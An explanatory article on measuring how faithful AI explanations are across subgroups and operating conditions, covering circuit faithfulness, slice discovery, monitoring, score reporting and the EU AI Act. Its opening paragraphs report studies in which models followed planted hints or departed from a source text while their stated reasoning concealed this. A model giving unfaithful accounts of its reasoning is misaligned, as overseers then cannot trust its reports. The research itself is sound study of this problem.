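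Training can also change how faithful a model's explanations are. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a model learned arithmetic from problems that included hints. As training continued, it followed wrong hints more often, but its reasoning still rarely mentioned them. An explanation score from early in training would therefore not have applied to the finished model.

The topic also matters. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studies models that depart from a source text they were asked to represent accurately. Claude argued in its reasoning that the source was misinformation in 65% of cases overall and 97% of those on safety and social topics. When GPT-4o departed from the source, its reasoning most often discussed the document's structure and never mentioned the departure. Someone monitoring the reasoning would therefore have been more likely to notice the problem in Claude, but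 only if they knew the original task.

### Simplified accounts on unfamiliar inputs

Much like the surrogates described earlier, explanations of a model's internal workings can match the model on familiar inputs and fail elsewhere. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the closing brackets in sequences such as ([])[]. Transformers use components called attention heads to select the earlier symbols that matter at each position.

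To simplify a head, the researchers recorded its activity on 1,000 training sequences and kept only the few directions along which that activity varied most. They put the simplified head back into the network and counted how often the predictions stayed the same. With four directions, the predictions matched almost 100% of the time on sequences with familiar structures. On unfamiliar structures, the original network remained almost perfect but the simplified one often disagreed with it, so a researcher who relied on the simplified version would have underestimated the original.

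A different simplification, in which the head used only the symbol it weighted most, also worked well on unfamiliar structures. It diverged from the original model only on sequences with deeper nesting than any in training, where it was slightly more accurate. So where an explanation fails depends on how the researchers simplified the model, and the explanation can make the model look either worse or better than it is.

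The building example shows how the first kind of failure can arise. If an engineer recorded the model's activity only on cooling days, the mode would never vary, and a simplified model could leave it out and still have perfect fidelity on those days. It would then fail on heating days, as the engineer's surrogate did. Friedman and colleagues suggest that adding unfamiliar examples to the sample might narrow some gaps. Adding them might not close the gaps, because a feature that varies little can still be important.

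They found a similar gap with larger networks that had learned to complete Java code. The simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go, though deeper nesting in Java made no visible difference. The gap was small for spaces and Java keywords but large when the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. In one case, simplifying a single attention head reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and 61% in an unfamiliar language. If the easier predictions were more common, an average over all characters would mostly reflect them.

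These networks were still small, and the researchers simplified only one head at a time. The dictionary-based explainers in the 2026 study described earlier also became less faithful on unfamiliar text.

### Circuits that match the average but not the prompt

A circuit is a part of a network that researchers believe carries out a particular task. One of the most studied is in GPT-2, an early language model. It completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". To test the circuit, researchers replace the activity of everything outside it, usually with an average over similar sentences containing other names. They then calculate

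fidelity = (circuit's score for Mary − its score for John) ÷ (full model's score for Mary − its score for John)

The researchers who discovered the circuit reported an average faithfulness score of 87%. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) examined the scores for individual sentences. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few sentences scored in the tens of thousands of percent. They conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not for many individual sentences.

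Scores on this measure can exceed 100%, because a circuit can favour Mary more strongly than the full model does. A circuit that scored 150% on half the sentences and 24% on the other half would also average 87%. Averaging each score's distance from 100% would prevent the high and low scores from cancelling, and would show that this circuit is off by an average of 63 points.

Even the order of the names affected the circuit's score, which was consistently higher on sentences that begin with "John and Mary" than on those that begin with "Mary and John", when John is the one buying the flowers. The scores also depended on which parts of the network Miller and colleagues replaced and what they replaced them with. They argue that this choice partly defines the task. Replacing activity with zeros tests whether the circuit can predict both that a name comes next and which name it is, while replacing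 it with an average over similar sentences tests only which name, because a name comes next in all of them.

*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports separate circuit scores for two kinds of sentence that readers often misread at first, such as "The guide knew the mountain was steep" and "While the guest ate the cake fell". A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model. In a Gemma model, the circuits scored 0.07 for the first kind and 0.23 for the second. In the much smaller Pythia-70m, the circuit for the second kind scored 3.48, so its preference between possible continuations was more than three times as strong as the full model's.

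### One step in a long sequence of actions

An agent may take dozens of steps to complete a task, and an explanation can be accurate for every step without explaining why the task failed. Suppose an agent writes down the wrong date at step 3 and pays for a flight on that date at step 20. An attribution for the payment correctly gives the stored date the most weight and gets a high deletion score, but it doesn't show how the wrong date got there. Averaging over the steps can also hide a bad explanation of the step where the error occurred, since the average is still 0.95 if the explanation of step 3 scores 0 and the other 19 score 1.

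Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, argue that explanations of agents should cover the whole sequence of actions. They recorded agents doing airline customer-service and web research tasks, then used GPT-5 to check each record for six kinds of problem, such as choosing the wrong tool or losing track of the state of the task. GPT-5 was not told whether the agent had succeeded.

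In the airline tasks, the agent lost track in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. These rates correspond to 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes, although the paper reports 22 failures and 28 successes elsewhere. With only 50 runs and six problems to compare, some of the difference could be due to chance.

The web tasks provide even less evidence. GPT-5 found a wrong choice of tool in 48% of failed runs and in neither of the two successful ones. If such mistakes were equally common in successful runs, the chance of finding none in two runs would still be about one in four. The paper nevertheless calls the choice of tool a decisive cause of failure.

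Chaduvula and colleagues also say that attributions can't reliably diagnose an agent's failures, but they didn't compute attributions for the agent's individual steps. They trained a logistic regression to predict success from the six problems and applied SHAP to it, so the attributions explain the regression rather than the agent. The argument that a good explanation of one step may not explain the whole sequence is still sound, but the experiment doesn't measure how often this happens.

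It also doesn't test whether the problems GPT-5 found caused the failures. Researchers could check this by planting a fault at a known step, as they plant hints in questions, and counting how often the explanation identifies that step. They could then compare the results for early and late faults, or for short and long tasks.

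## How can failing conditions be found when nobody has named them?

An evaluator who suspects a problem on heating days can score those days separately. A failure in a condition that nobody thought to check is harder to find, especially if it appears only when two ordinary conditions occur together. But if every explanation has its own score and someone has recorded the circumstances of each case, a computer can search for the conditions in which scores are low.

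### Searching with a decision tree

One way to do this is to treat the explanation score as something to predict. A decision tree splits the cases in two with a yes-or-no question about one variable, then splits each part again, and so on. The groups at the end are its leaves. The search has five steps:

1. Explain every case and score each explanation.
2. Set some of the cases aside.
3. On the rest, fit a shallow tree that predicts the score from the model's inputs and any recorded conditions, including ones the model never receives, such as the camera type or software version.
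4. Take the leaves with the worst average scores as candidate slices.
5. Score each candidate slice again on the cases set aside, with a random control.

A tree only two or three questions deep gives each leaf a short description, such as "heating days in summer", which an engineer can turn into a warning label. The tree should not use the true outcome, since users don't know it when they read the explanation. The random control is needed because the tree isolates low scores whatever their cause. Deletion scores tend to be low when a model is very confident, so a tree that includes the model's confidence may find a weakness of the metric instead of bad explanations.

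### A failure that neither variable reveals

In the milder climate, half of the office building's days are cooling days. Suppose the program that explains the model's predictions stores both correct formulas as surrogates but chooses between them by the calendar, using the cooling formula in the summer half of the year and the heating formula in the winter half. On a cold day in May, the building is heating but the program uses the cooling formula. If every day has 8 hours of sun, the wrong formula is off by 160 kWh and the right one is exact. The table shows the average error over 400 days.

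| | Cooling | Heating | Both modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer half | 0 kWh (160 days) | 160 kWh (40 days) | 32 kWh |
| Winter half | 160 kWh (40 days) | 0 kWh (160 days) | 32 kWh |
| Whole year | 32 kWh | 32 kWh | 32 kWh |

An evaluator who compared summer with winter, or cooling with heating, would find no difference in error, even though all of it is in two of the four combinations.

An ordinary decision tree could miss this too. It splits the data on one variable at a time, always the one that most reduces the variation in scores within the resulting groups. Splitting by season or mode alone doesn't reduce the variation at all. Splitting weekdays from weekends probably reduces it slightly, because one of those groups will happen to contain a larger share of bad days. The tree therefore starts with an irrelevant split, and if it is only two levels deep, it can't then split by both season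 and mode. Such an exact balance is rare in real data, but a near-balance can have the same effect.

The evaluator can avoid this by trying every pair of conditions. Twenty yes-or-no conditions give 190 pairs and 760 combinations, few enough for a computer to check them all. The variation within each combination of season and mode is zero.

A wider search also produces more false alarms. Suppose one group is the ten Mondays with more than 80 people in the building, and the program happened to use the wrong formula on five of them. The group's average error is 80 kWh, two and a half times the overall average. Since the program uses the wrong formula on a fifth of all days, a random group of ten days would have an average error at least this high about 3% of the time. Among 760 groups of that size, about 25 would have such an error by chance.

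Testing on the cases that were set aside exposes most of these. The Monday group's error will probably fall back towards 32 kWh, while the error on summer heating days will still be 160 kWh. Setting aside whole months is safer than setting aside scattered days, because neighbouring days resemble each other.

### Slice discovery for prediction errors

Machine-learning researchers call this kind of search slice discovery. They have developed it mainly to find groups of cases for which a model makes unusually many wrong predictions. *Domino* (2022) defines a model's performance as degraded on a slice if

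average score inside the slice < average score outside it − ε

where a higher score is better and ε is a tolerance that depends on the application. The score in *Domino* compares predictions with true outcomes, but a fidelity score would fit the same inequality.

To be useful, a slice needs a low average and members that share something a person can recognise. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), which tests slice discovery with human users, treats each slice as a source of hypotheses. A user inspects the cases and guesses what they share, and the researchers then check whether the model does worse on the group the user described.

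Other work tries to make slices easier to understand or find them with less effort. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) selects which errors a human annotator should examine. On several slices of a toxic-comment dataset, it achieved competitive accuracy using only 2% to 10% of the available information about which comments belonged to the slice. *CB-SLICE* (2026) uses models that first predict human-readable concepts and then base their final prediction on them, so a systematic error can be traced to the concepts behind it.

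Published work that applies slice discovery to explanation scores is hard to find. Balagopalan and colleagues probably come closest, but they compared groups named in advance, such as men and women. They also note that LIME's settings, including the number of altered copies and the number of features in the explanation, can affect fidelity gaps. A slice found with one setting may therefore disappear with another, so the search should be repeated with the settings that users will get.

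### Hidden groups in chest X-rays

A large clinical study shows what slice discovery can find and how its results can mislead. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to detect enlarged hearts, using 178,684 chest X-rays. They then sorted another 22,263 images into 15 groups with a simplified version of *Domino*. This version clusters images by the classifier's predictions and by features from CLIP, a general-purpose model of images and text. It doesn't use the true diagnosis, as the original does, so a hospital could assign new patients to the groups immediately. The researchers then measured the classifier's performance in each group on 22,281 test images.

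Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the 15 discovered groups. In 11 of them, it differed significantly from accuracy on the remaining images, after a correction for multiple tests. Accuracy ranged only from 0.80 to 0.94 across the 17 groups based on recorded information, such as sex, age and X-ray angle, and it differed significantly in 8 of them. The study scored only predictions, not explanations.

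The widest gap is less surprising given the classifier's overall performance. The classifier had an accuracy of 0.87, detected 47% of enlarged hearts and correctly cleared 94% of the other images, which implies that about 58% of its positive reports and 91% of its negative reports were right. Dividing the images by the classifier's answer alone would therefore have given accuracies of about 0.58 and 0.91, a gap almost as wide as the one among the 15 groups. The group with the lowest accuracy consists almost entirely of positive reports, so its accuracy of 0.61 is about what one would expect from any group of them.

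When deletion scores are lower for one predicted class, a search for poor explanations may simply find that class again if it uses the model's output. An evaluator should compare any slice the search finds with a simple split by predicted class.

Many images in the second-worst group, where accuracy was 0.76, showed pacemakers, which suggested that the classifier was relying on them. Bissoto and colleagues retrained the classifier to do better on its worst group, using membership in this discovered group as the group label. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the detection and clearance rates, rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on a small set of 200 test images with pacemaker labels.

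Another test of the search used X-rays with an added bright vertical line, an added hospital tag, both or neither. The clustering separated all four combinations. An analyst who knew about only one of the two marks would have missed much larger gaps caused by the other.

Clustering can find conditions that nobody recorded, which a decision tree can't do unless some recorded variable happens to track them. But clusters don't come with descriptions, as a tree's leaves do. Bissoto and colleagues, for example, could not link one of their groups strongly to any recorded characteristic. When they replaced CLIP with a version trained on biomedical data, the performance gaps were similar but the groups were different, with more of them linked to lung disease, so there is no single correct set of hidden groups to find.

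This approach would be easy to adapt to explanations. An evaluator could keep the same clusters, compute a fidelity score for each test image, and compare the average scores across clusters.

### Splitting the data until explanations agree

Regional explanations use decision trees to divide the data into regions where different explanation methods give similar answers, rather than to look for low scores.

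*Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with a model that returns feature A when feature C is positive and feature B otherwise. All three features are spread evenly between −1 and 1. Partial dependence gives C no importance, because A and B both average zero. Permutation importance gives C high importance, because it measures how much the prediction changes when C's value is replaced with values from other cases. SHAP's result falls in between. Once the data is split at a value of C close to zero, the three methods give largely the same result, with A important where C is positive and B important where C is negative.

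The three methods disagree because features interact, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on another. Laberge and colleagues prove that the methods agree if the model only adds up a separate effect for each feature. They therefore use a tree to search for regions where the model comes close to this. The tree needs only the model's outputs, not the true outcomes.

In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to disagreements caused by correlated features. In one test they modelled hourly bicycle rentals, which peak at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days. They compared the partial dependence plot with the curves for individual cases that it averages. For a boosted decision tree model, regions from one level of splitting left 30% of the original disagreement on test data, two levels left 12%, and three left 4%.

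The method works best when a feature's effect changes abruptly, as it does between working days and holidays. If the effect changes gradually, the method may need many regions, which makes the explanation hard to read.

In the office building, a regional method would separate cooling days from heating days, because the model treats sunshine differently in each. This would help with SHAP, which did worse than chance on a heating day because its background data came from all days. But it wouldn't find the calendar error, because the model doesn't use the season and the error is in the program that chooses the formula. Finding it requires scoring the explanations that users receive.

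Laberge and Ahmad prove in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping* that interactions between features can also make fidelity metrics disagree. They reduce the disagreement by grouping interacting features. In the earlier example of a machine with two sensors, deleting sensor 1 and keeping only sensor 1 gave opposite results for the same explanation. If the two sensors count as one feature, deleting that feature always removes the stop signal and keeping it always preserves the signal, so the two tests agree.

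### Monitoring explanations in use

A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, but it can compute a deletion score as soon as the model has made its prediction. This takes only a few more queries to the model, with some features replaced. Comparing a surrogate with the model doesn't require the true outcome either. The bank can therefore monitor fidelity from the first day of use, before it can measure accuracy.

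Once a search has identified weak slices, the bank can track the average fidelity in each one. If the random controls make this too slow, a random sample of cases from each slice is enough. The bank can also rerun the search on recent cases to look for new weak slices.

Two commercial tools, Amazon's SageMaker Model Monitor and Google's Vertex AI, monitor attributions without true outcomes and treat changes in feature importance as a possible sign that the model is getting worse (Decker, Thon and colleagues, 2024, *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*). Decker and colleagues say it is unclear when this works, since a model may cope well with a shift in an important feature, and attributions computed on shifted data may be unreliable.

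### When attributions change but fidelity does not

In *Explanation Shift*, Carlos Mougan and colleagues developed a detector for changes in attributions. They compute SHAP values for a sample that resembles the training data and for new cases, then train a simple classifier to tell the two sets of values apart. If its AUROC is about 0.5, it can't distinguish them and there is no sign of a shift. If the AUROC is higher, the classifier's coefficients show which features' attributions have changed.

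The detector can pick up changes that don't show in the predictions. In the earlier example of a model that adds two features, the distribution of predictions stays the same when the features swap ranges. But the first feature's attributions, computed with the old background data, now range from 0.5 to 1.5 instead of from −0.5 to 0.5. These ranges meet only at 0.5, so the detector could separate old cases from new ones almost perfectly.

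None of the explanations has become less accurate. The model still adds the two features, and the SHAP values still correctly measure how far each one is from its old average. The alarm means that the model is being used in a new situation, and updating the background data would stop it.

An evaluator who monitors both attributions and fidelity can tell these situations apart:

| | Fidelity holds | Fidelity falls |
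|---|---|---|
| **Attributions hold** | No sign of a problem | The engineer's fixed cooling formula, as heating days become more common |
| **Attributions shift** | The two features that swap ranges | New inputs that the explanation method can't approximate well |

Even a result in the top-left cell doesn't rule out a problem, because the relation between inputs and outcomes may have changed while the model stayed the same. *Explanation Shift* acknowledges that the detector can't find such concept shifts or predict how much performance will fall. A 2022 workshop version of the paper presented shifted attributions as an indicator of declining performance, but its example of concept shift compared two models trained on different outcomes. Training the second model would already require the new outcomes.

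Mougan and colleagues also tried the detector on census data. They trained a model on people in California in 2014 to predict whether a commute takes more than 20 minutes, then applied it to data from 2018. The 2018 attributions were closest to the original ones for California and furthest from them for Puerto Rico, with citizenship status contributing most to the difference. The experiment shows where the attributions differed, but the researchers didn't test whether they were less faithful there.

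### Which subgroups caused the change?

When a model's average prediction changes, an analyst will want to know which changes in the population were responsible. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) divides the change among subgroups whose shares have risen or fallen. It uses conditional shares, such as the proportion of employed applicants who earn under $50,000. These are easier to change one at a time than each subgroup's share of all applicants, because those shares must add up to 100%.

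Suppose the model for the building in the warm climate predicts an average of 480 kWh on cooling days, 300 on sunny heating days and 360 on overcast heating days. In the first year, 5% of days are heating days and two thirds of those are sunny, so the average prediction is 472 kWh. In the second year, half of all days are heating days but only a third of those are sunny, so the average falls to 410 kWh.

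The method changes one share at a time, in every possible order, and averages the effects, as SHAP does with features:

| What changed | Effect if changed first | Effect if changed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of heating days | −72 | −63 | −67.5 |
| Share of heating days that are sunny | +1 | +10 | +5.5 |

The two averages add up to the full change of −62 kWh. The increase in heating days lowered the average prediction, and the loss of sunshine on those days offset a little of that drop.

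If the model is itself a decision tree, as in this example, its splits define the subgroups and account for the whole change. For a model made of many trees, Bewley and colleagues analyse each tree separately, choose the one that accounts for the largest share of the change, and report the rest as "unexplained". For other models, such as neural networks, they fit a surrogate tree. In a breast cancer dataset, a model's predicted rate of malignancy was 25.3 percentage points lower for later cases than for those from January 1989. The best of the model's 100 trees left 0.4% of this drop unexplained, compared with 31.2% for the worst. A different tree could divide the same drop among different subgroups, so there may be other good descriptions of the change.

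SHAPSHIFT explains changes in predictions, but the same calculation would work for fidelity scores. For the earlier fall in method A's average fidelity, it would attribute about three quarters of the loss to the changed shares of the two conditions and leave the rest unexplained. A large unexplained part would mean that explanations had become less faithful within the known subgroups, so the evaluator should run the search again on the new cases.

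## How should explanation scores be reported by group or condition?

Before computing scores, the evaluator should write down which groups and conditions the report will cover, so that nobody can pick the flattering ones afterwards. Each needs a definition precise enough that another person would sort the cases the same way. "Overload", for example, might mean more than 110% of a pump's rated load.

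Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, conclude from automated driving that the conditions of use are part of any claim about performance. Companies testing automated cars in California had to report their mileage and how often the automated system disengaged. They chose different routes and vehicles, so a low disengagement rate could mean a better system or easier roads. By that standard, reporting an explanation method's fidelity as 0.82 is incomplete without a condition such as "under normal load".

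Slices found by a search belong in a separate table, with scores from cases the search did not use. Overlapping groups, such as women and people over 60, also need separate tables, because the shares in each table must add up to 100%.

### A filled-in report

Suppose a model predicts when factory pumps will need repair, and an evaluator scores its explanations on 1,000 test cases. The metric is a deletion score scaled from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The numbers are invented, and the scores in every slice have a standard deviation of 0.25.

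| Slice | Test cases | Mean score | 95% interval | 10th percentile | Random control | Expected share in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal load | 600 | 0.82 | 0.80–0.84 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 45% |
| Light load | 240 | 0.78 | 0.75–0.81 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 15% |
| Start-up | 80 | 0.70 | 0.65–0.75 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Overload | 40 | 0.55 | 0.47–0.63 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 20% |
| Faulty sensor | 40 | 0.61 | 0.53–0.69 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 10% |

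Four summary figures go below the table:

- Average over the test set: 0.78
- Worst slice: overload, 0.55
- Largest gap between slices: 0.27, between normal load and overload (95% interval 0.19 to 0.35)
- Average reweighted to the expected mix: 0.73

Each figure helps with a different decision:

| Figure | Decision |
|---|---|
| Test cases | Whether to collect more data before judging the slice |
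| Mean score | Which condition to investigate first |
| 95% interval | Whether a difference is large enough to act on |
| 10th percentile | Whether a technician can rely on a single explanation |
| Random control | Whether the explanations are worth showing in this condition |
| Worst slice | What a warning label should say |
| Largest gap | Whether to look for a cause that affects some conditions more than others |
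| Expected shares and reweighted average | Which explanation method to choose for this factory |

The mean scores alone would mislead the factory in two ways. Explanations at start-up average 0.70, but one in ten scores 0.05 or less. Explanations for pumps with a faulty sensor have a higher mean than those for overloaded pumps, but they score only 0.16 above the random control, compared with 0.34 under overload. The factory may therefore have more reason to withhold explanations when a sensor is faulty than when a pump is overloaded.

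The reweighted average weights each condition by its expected share of the factory's cases instead of its share of the test set, and assumes that the score for each condition will stay the same. Overloads make up 4% of the test cases but an expected 20% of this factory's, so the factory's average is lower than the test set's.

Reweighting also widens the average's margin of error from ±0.015 to about ±0.021. More than half of the variance now comes from the 40 overload cases, so testing more overloaded pumps would narrow the margin most for this factory.

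### How many cases does a slice need?

The margin of error for a slice's mean is

margin = 1.96 × s/√n

where s is the standard deviation of the scores and n is the number of cases. The ratio s/√n is the standard error, and for a reasonably large sample, 95% of sample means fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true mean. With a standard deviation of 0.25, 40 cases give a margin of about ±0.08. A margin of ±0.05 takes about 97 cases, and halving any margin takes four times as many.

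If only 4% of cases are overloads, a random test set would need about 2,400 cases to include 97 of them. Deliberately collecting extra overload cases is usually easier. This doesn't distort the conditional scores, and reweighting corrects the average.

The 10th percentile is harder to estimate than the mean. With 40 cases, the evaluator can be 97% confident only that it lies between the lowest and ninth-lowest scores, which could be far apart.

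The formula for the margin also assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose the 40 overload cases are ten readings from each of four overloads, and scores from the same overload have a correlation of 0.5. The 40 readings carry about as much information as seven independent cases, and the margin is ±0.18. An evaluator can allow for this with a bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the data and measures how much the mean varies between them. It should draw whole overloads, each with all its readings. With only four overloads, the estimate will still be rough.

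These intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of test cases. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025) recommends two ways to measure uncertainty in feature rankings: resampling the data, and training the model several times with different seeds and subsamples. It notes that resampling is faster but mostly reflects the choice of data, while retraining captures more of the uncertainty. An evaluator could apply both methods to conditional scores. If the overload score is 0.55 for one trained model and 0.75 for another, an interval of 0.47 to 0.63 is too narrow for anyone who plans to retrain the model.

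### Why the worst slice looks worse than it is

Suppose a report has 20 slices with equally good explanations, and each slice's score has a standard error of 0.04. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the lowest will by chance fall an average of 1.87 standard errors, or about 0.07, below the true value. The highest will be too high by the same amount on average, so the report would show a gap of about 0.15 between the best and worst slices even though no real gap exists.

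The effect grows with the number of slices. The lowest score would be about 0.05 too low with five slices and 0.10 too low with 100. This makes worst-slice scores hard to compare between reports that use different numbers of slices.

The cleanest remedy, as with slices found by a search, is to score the worst slice again on new cases.

Partial pooling is an alternative when new cases are unavailable. It moves each slice's score towards the overall average:

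pooled score = w × slice's score + (1 − w) × overall average

w = τ²/(τ² + SE²)

SE is the slice's standard error and τ is the standard deviation of the slices' true scores. The evaluator can estimate τ² by subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance of the observed slice scores. Suppose τ is 0.04 and the overall average is 0.78. A slice with 40 cases has a standard error of about 0.04, so w is 0.5 and an observed score of 0.70 becomes 0.74.

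Pooled scores tend to be closer to the truth overall, but they can hide a real failure in a small slice. For a slice with 10 cases, the standard error is 0.08 and the slice's own score gets a weight (w) of only 0.2, so pooling would raise an observed score of 0.40 to 0.70. A report should therefore print the original scores beside the pooled ones.

Evaluators can also merge small slices, but they should decide which to merge before seeing the scores, based on how the system works. Merging overload with normal load would produce a large slice with a precisely estimated score of 0.80, which would hide the problem.

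### Testing many slices at once

If an evaluator tests 20 equally good slices at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so a slice is flagged only if its p-value is at most 0.05/20 = 0.0025. The corresponding margin of error for a slice with 40 cases widens from ±0.08 to ±0.12.

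Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. The evaluator sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict, because it limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged slices. It suits a first screening, when rechecking a flagged slice takes little work.

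All three corrections make it easier to overlook a bad slice, and a slice without a significant gap may just have too few cases. For a safety decision, it may be better to set a minimum score in advance and check whether each slice's whole interval lies above it, so that no slice passes just because it has little data. With a minimum of 0.60, the pump explanations pass under normal load, light load and start-up. The overload and faulty-sensor slices remain undecided because their intervals include 0.60.

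This approach needs no correction if the evaluator claims only that every slice meets the 0.60 minimum. The evaluator would make that claim wrongly only if a slice whose true score is below 0.60 passed its own test by chance.

### Are the explanations worse, or the cases harder?

A gap between slices may arise because one slice contains harder cases. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show this for predictions in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. Even the best possible model can perform differently across groups, however much data it learns from, because the groups' inputs or outcomes are distributed differently. Equal scores are therefore an unreliable test of fairness.

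Their remedy is to choose a control variable that might account for the gap and reweight the whole population to match the group's mix of that variable. Each person's weight is proportional to the probability that someone with their value of the control variable belongs to the group. The evaluator then compares the group's score with the reweighted population's score.

The same calculation works for explanation scores. Suppose a credit model's explanations score lower for borderline applicants, whose predicted probability is close to the cut-off, and half of the applicants in one group are borderline.

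| | Borderline | Clear-cut | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 0.50 (100 people) | 0.90 (100 people) | 0.70 |
| Everyone else | 0.60 (100 people) | 0.90 (700 people) | 0.86 |
| Whole population | 0.55 (200 people) | 0.90 (800 people) | 0.83 |
| Whole population, reweighted | 0.55 (half the weight) | 0.90 (half the weight) | 0.725 |

Half of the borderline applicants and an eighth of the clear-cut ones belong to the group, so the weights are 0.5 and 0.125. The group scores 0.13 below the population average but only 0.025 below the reweighted average. The group's higher proportion of borderline applicants therefore accounts for about four fifths of the gap. The remaining difference looks smaller because the reweighted population includes the group. The group scores 0.05 below everyone else when they are reweighted in the same way.

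Pfohl and colleagues tried their method on US census data, comparing racial and ethnic groups. Differences in the inputs explained more of the performance gaps when the models predicted income than when they predicted enrolment in public health insurance. The researchers recommend publishing the controlled comparison alongside the ordinary scores and using knowledge of how the data arose to choose the control variables.

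They also warn that the method can mislead when a model fits the data poorly. If the model doesn't receive group membership and the inputs relate to the outcome in the same way for every group, controlling for all the inputs removes the gap no matter how poorly the model fits.

This problem is worse for explanations, because fidelity doesn't depend on the true outcome. If neither the model nor the explainer receives a person's sex, a man and a woman with identical inputs get the same expected score. Controlling for every input would therefore eliminate any measured gap between men and women, including LIME's 20.6-point gap on the Adult income data, even though one sex would still get worse explanations.

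The evaluator should control only for factors that make cases harder but are unrelated to the explainer's quality. For example, probabilities move less when they are near 0 or 1. The controlled gap helps to explain the raw gap, but the evaluator should still report both, because a poor explanation doesn't help an applicant any more when many people in the same group are borderline cases.

A control variable must also take similar values in different slices. If every heating day is colder than every cooling day, reweighting all days to match the temperatures of heating days leaves only the heating days, so the remaining gap is zero by construction.

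### What existing reporting formats require

Of four recent formats for evaluating explanations, only one routinely computes scores by group, and none requires scores for each operating condition.

| Format | What it covers | Closest it comes to conditional scores |
|---|---|---|
| XAI Evaluation Card | A new explanation metric | Conditions in which the metric fails |
| Explainability card for medical imaging | An explanation method in a medical device | Conditions in which the method fails |
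| CLIX-M | Explanations in clinical decision tools | Main features for correct and incorrect predictions |
| OpenXAI | Attribution methods on shared datasets | Average scores for a majority and a minority group |

*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) proposes a one-page card for any paper that introduces a metric. The card has fields for the metric's assumptions, the type of model and data, known failures, and ways a method could score well without being better. Gipiškis and Kurasova drew on eleven surveys of XAI evaluation, which showed that researchers often report results without saying in what context they are valid. However, the card documents the metric itself and has no field for results by group or condition.

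It also has no field for whether high or low scores are good, and the authors' example shows why one would help. Their filled-in card covers the deletion area from *RISE*, which is small for a faithful explanation, but the card treats a high score as good.

Lago and colleagues designed their card to accompany medical imaging devices. Manufacturers would describe the explanation method, its intended users and the cases where it fails or underperforms, then report scores for consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness. The card sets no pass marks, because acceptable scores depend on the application. Lago and colleagues recommend testing consistency under clinically relevant variations, such as radiation dose, but they don't call for scores by patient group. Breast density would be an obvious way to divide their own mammograms, since their model detected lesions perfectly in fatty tissue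 and did worse as density increased.

CLIX-M is a 14-item checklist for researchers, reviewers and developers of clinical tools. In the item on bias and fairness, Brankovic and colleagues ask developers to report how they used explanations to look for bias in the model, but not to compare explanation quality across groups. Another item is a comparison of the features that contributed most to correct and incorrect predictions, but not of the quality of the explanations. A third is the fraction of explanations that are correct, which developers could report as a single overall figure. Brankovic and colleagues describe the checklist as provisional and plan a wider expert consultation, so they could still add an item on explanation scores by group or condition.

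*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to the report described here. It is open-source software that compares six attribution methods with a random control. The software can average every metric separately for a majority and a minority group, and the paper reports standard errors.

On a dataset of credit applicants, disturbing the features that SHAP ranked highest changed a logistic regression's predicted probability by 0.045 on average. The best methods scored 0.076 and random attributions scored 0.039, so SHAP did only slightly better than random attributions on this test.

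The paper's main comparison of groups, though, covers only men and women in two datasets and uses one metric, the change in the prediction when the less important features are disturbed. Agarwal and colleagues treat a "huge difference" between groups as evidence of unfairness without defining "huge". They also describe their stability scores on the German credit data as averages over 1,000 test cases, but the whole dataset, including the training data, has only 1,000 people. Reporting the size of each group would have revealed the mistake.

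### Does EU law require it?

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act lists what the provider of a high-risk AI system must tell the organisations that use it. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, which includes the amendments of July 2026, the provider's instructions must describe how the system performs for specific people or groups "when appropriate". A separate point covers the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, "where applicable".

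The article doesn't expressly require explanation scores for each group. It lists performance and explanation separately, so "performance" most naturally refers to how well the system does its main job, such as assessing applicants. A provider could apparently report accuracy for men and for women, state that the system produces SHAP values, and never measure whether those values are equally faithful for both. One could argue for a broader reading, because the article also requires that users be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately, which is harder when explanations fail for one group.

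The article partly covers operating conditions. It requires providers to disclose known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect the system's accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity, but this list also omits explanation quality.

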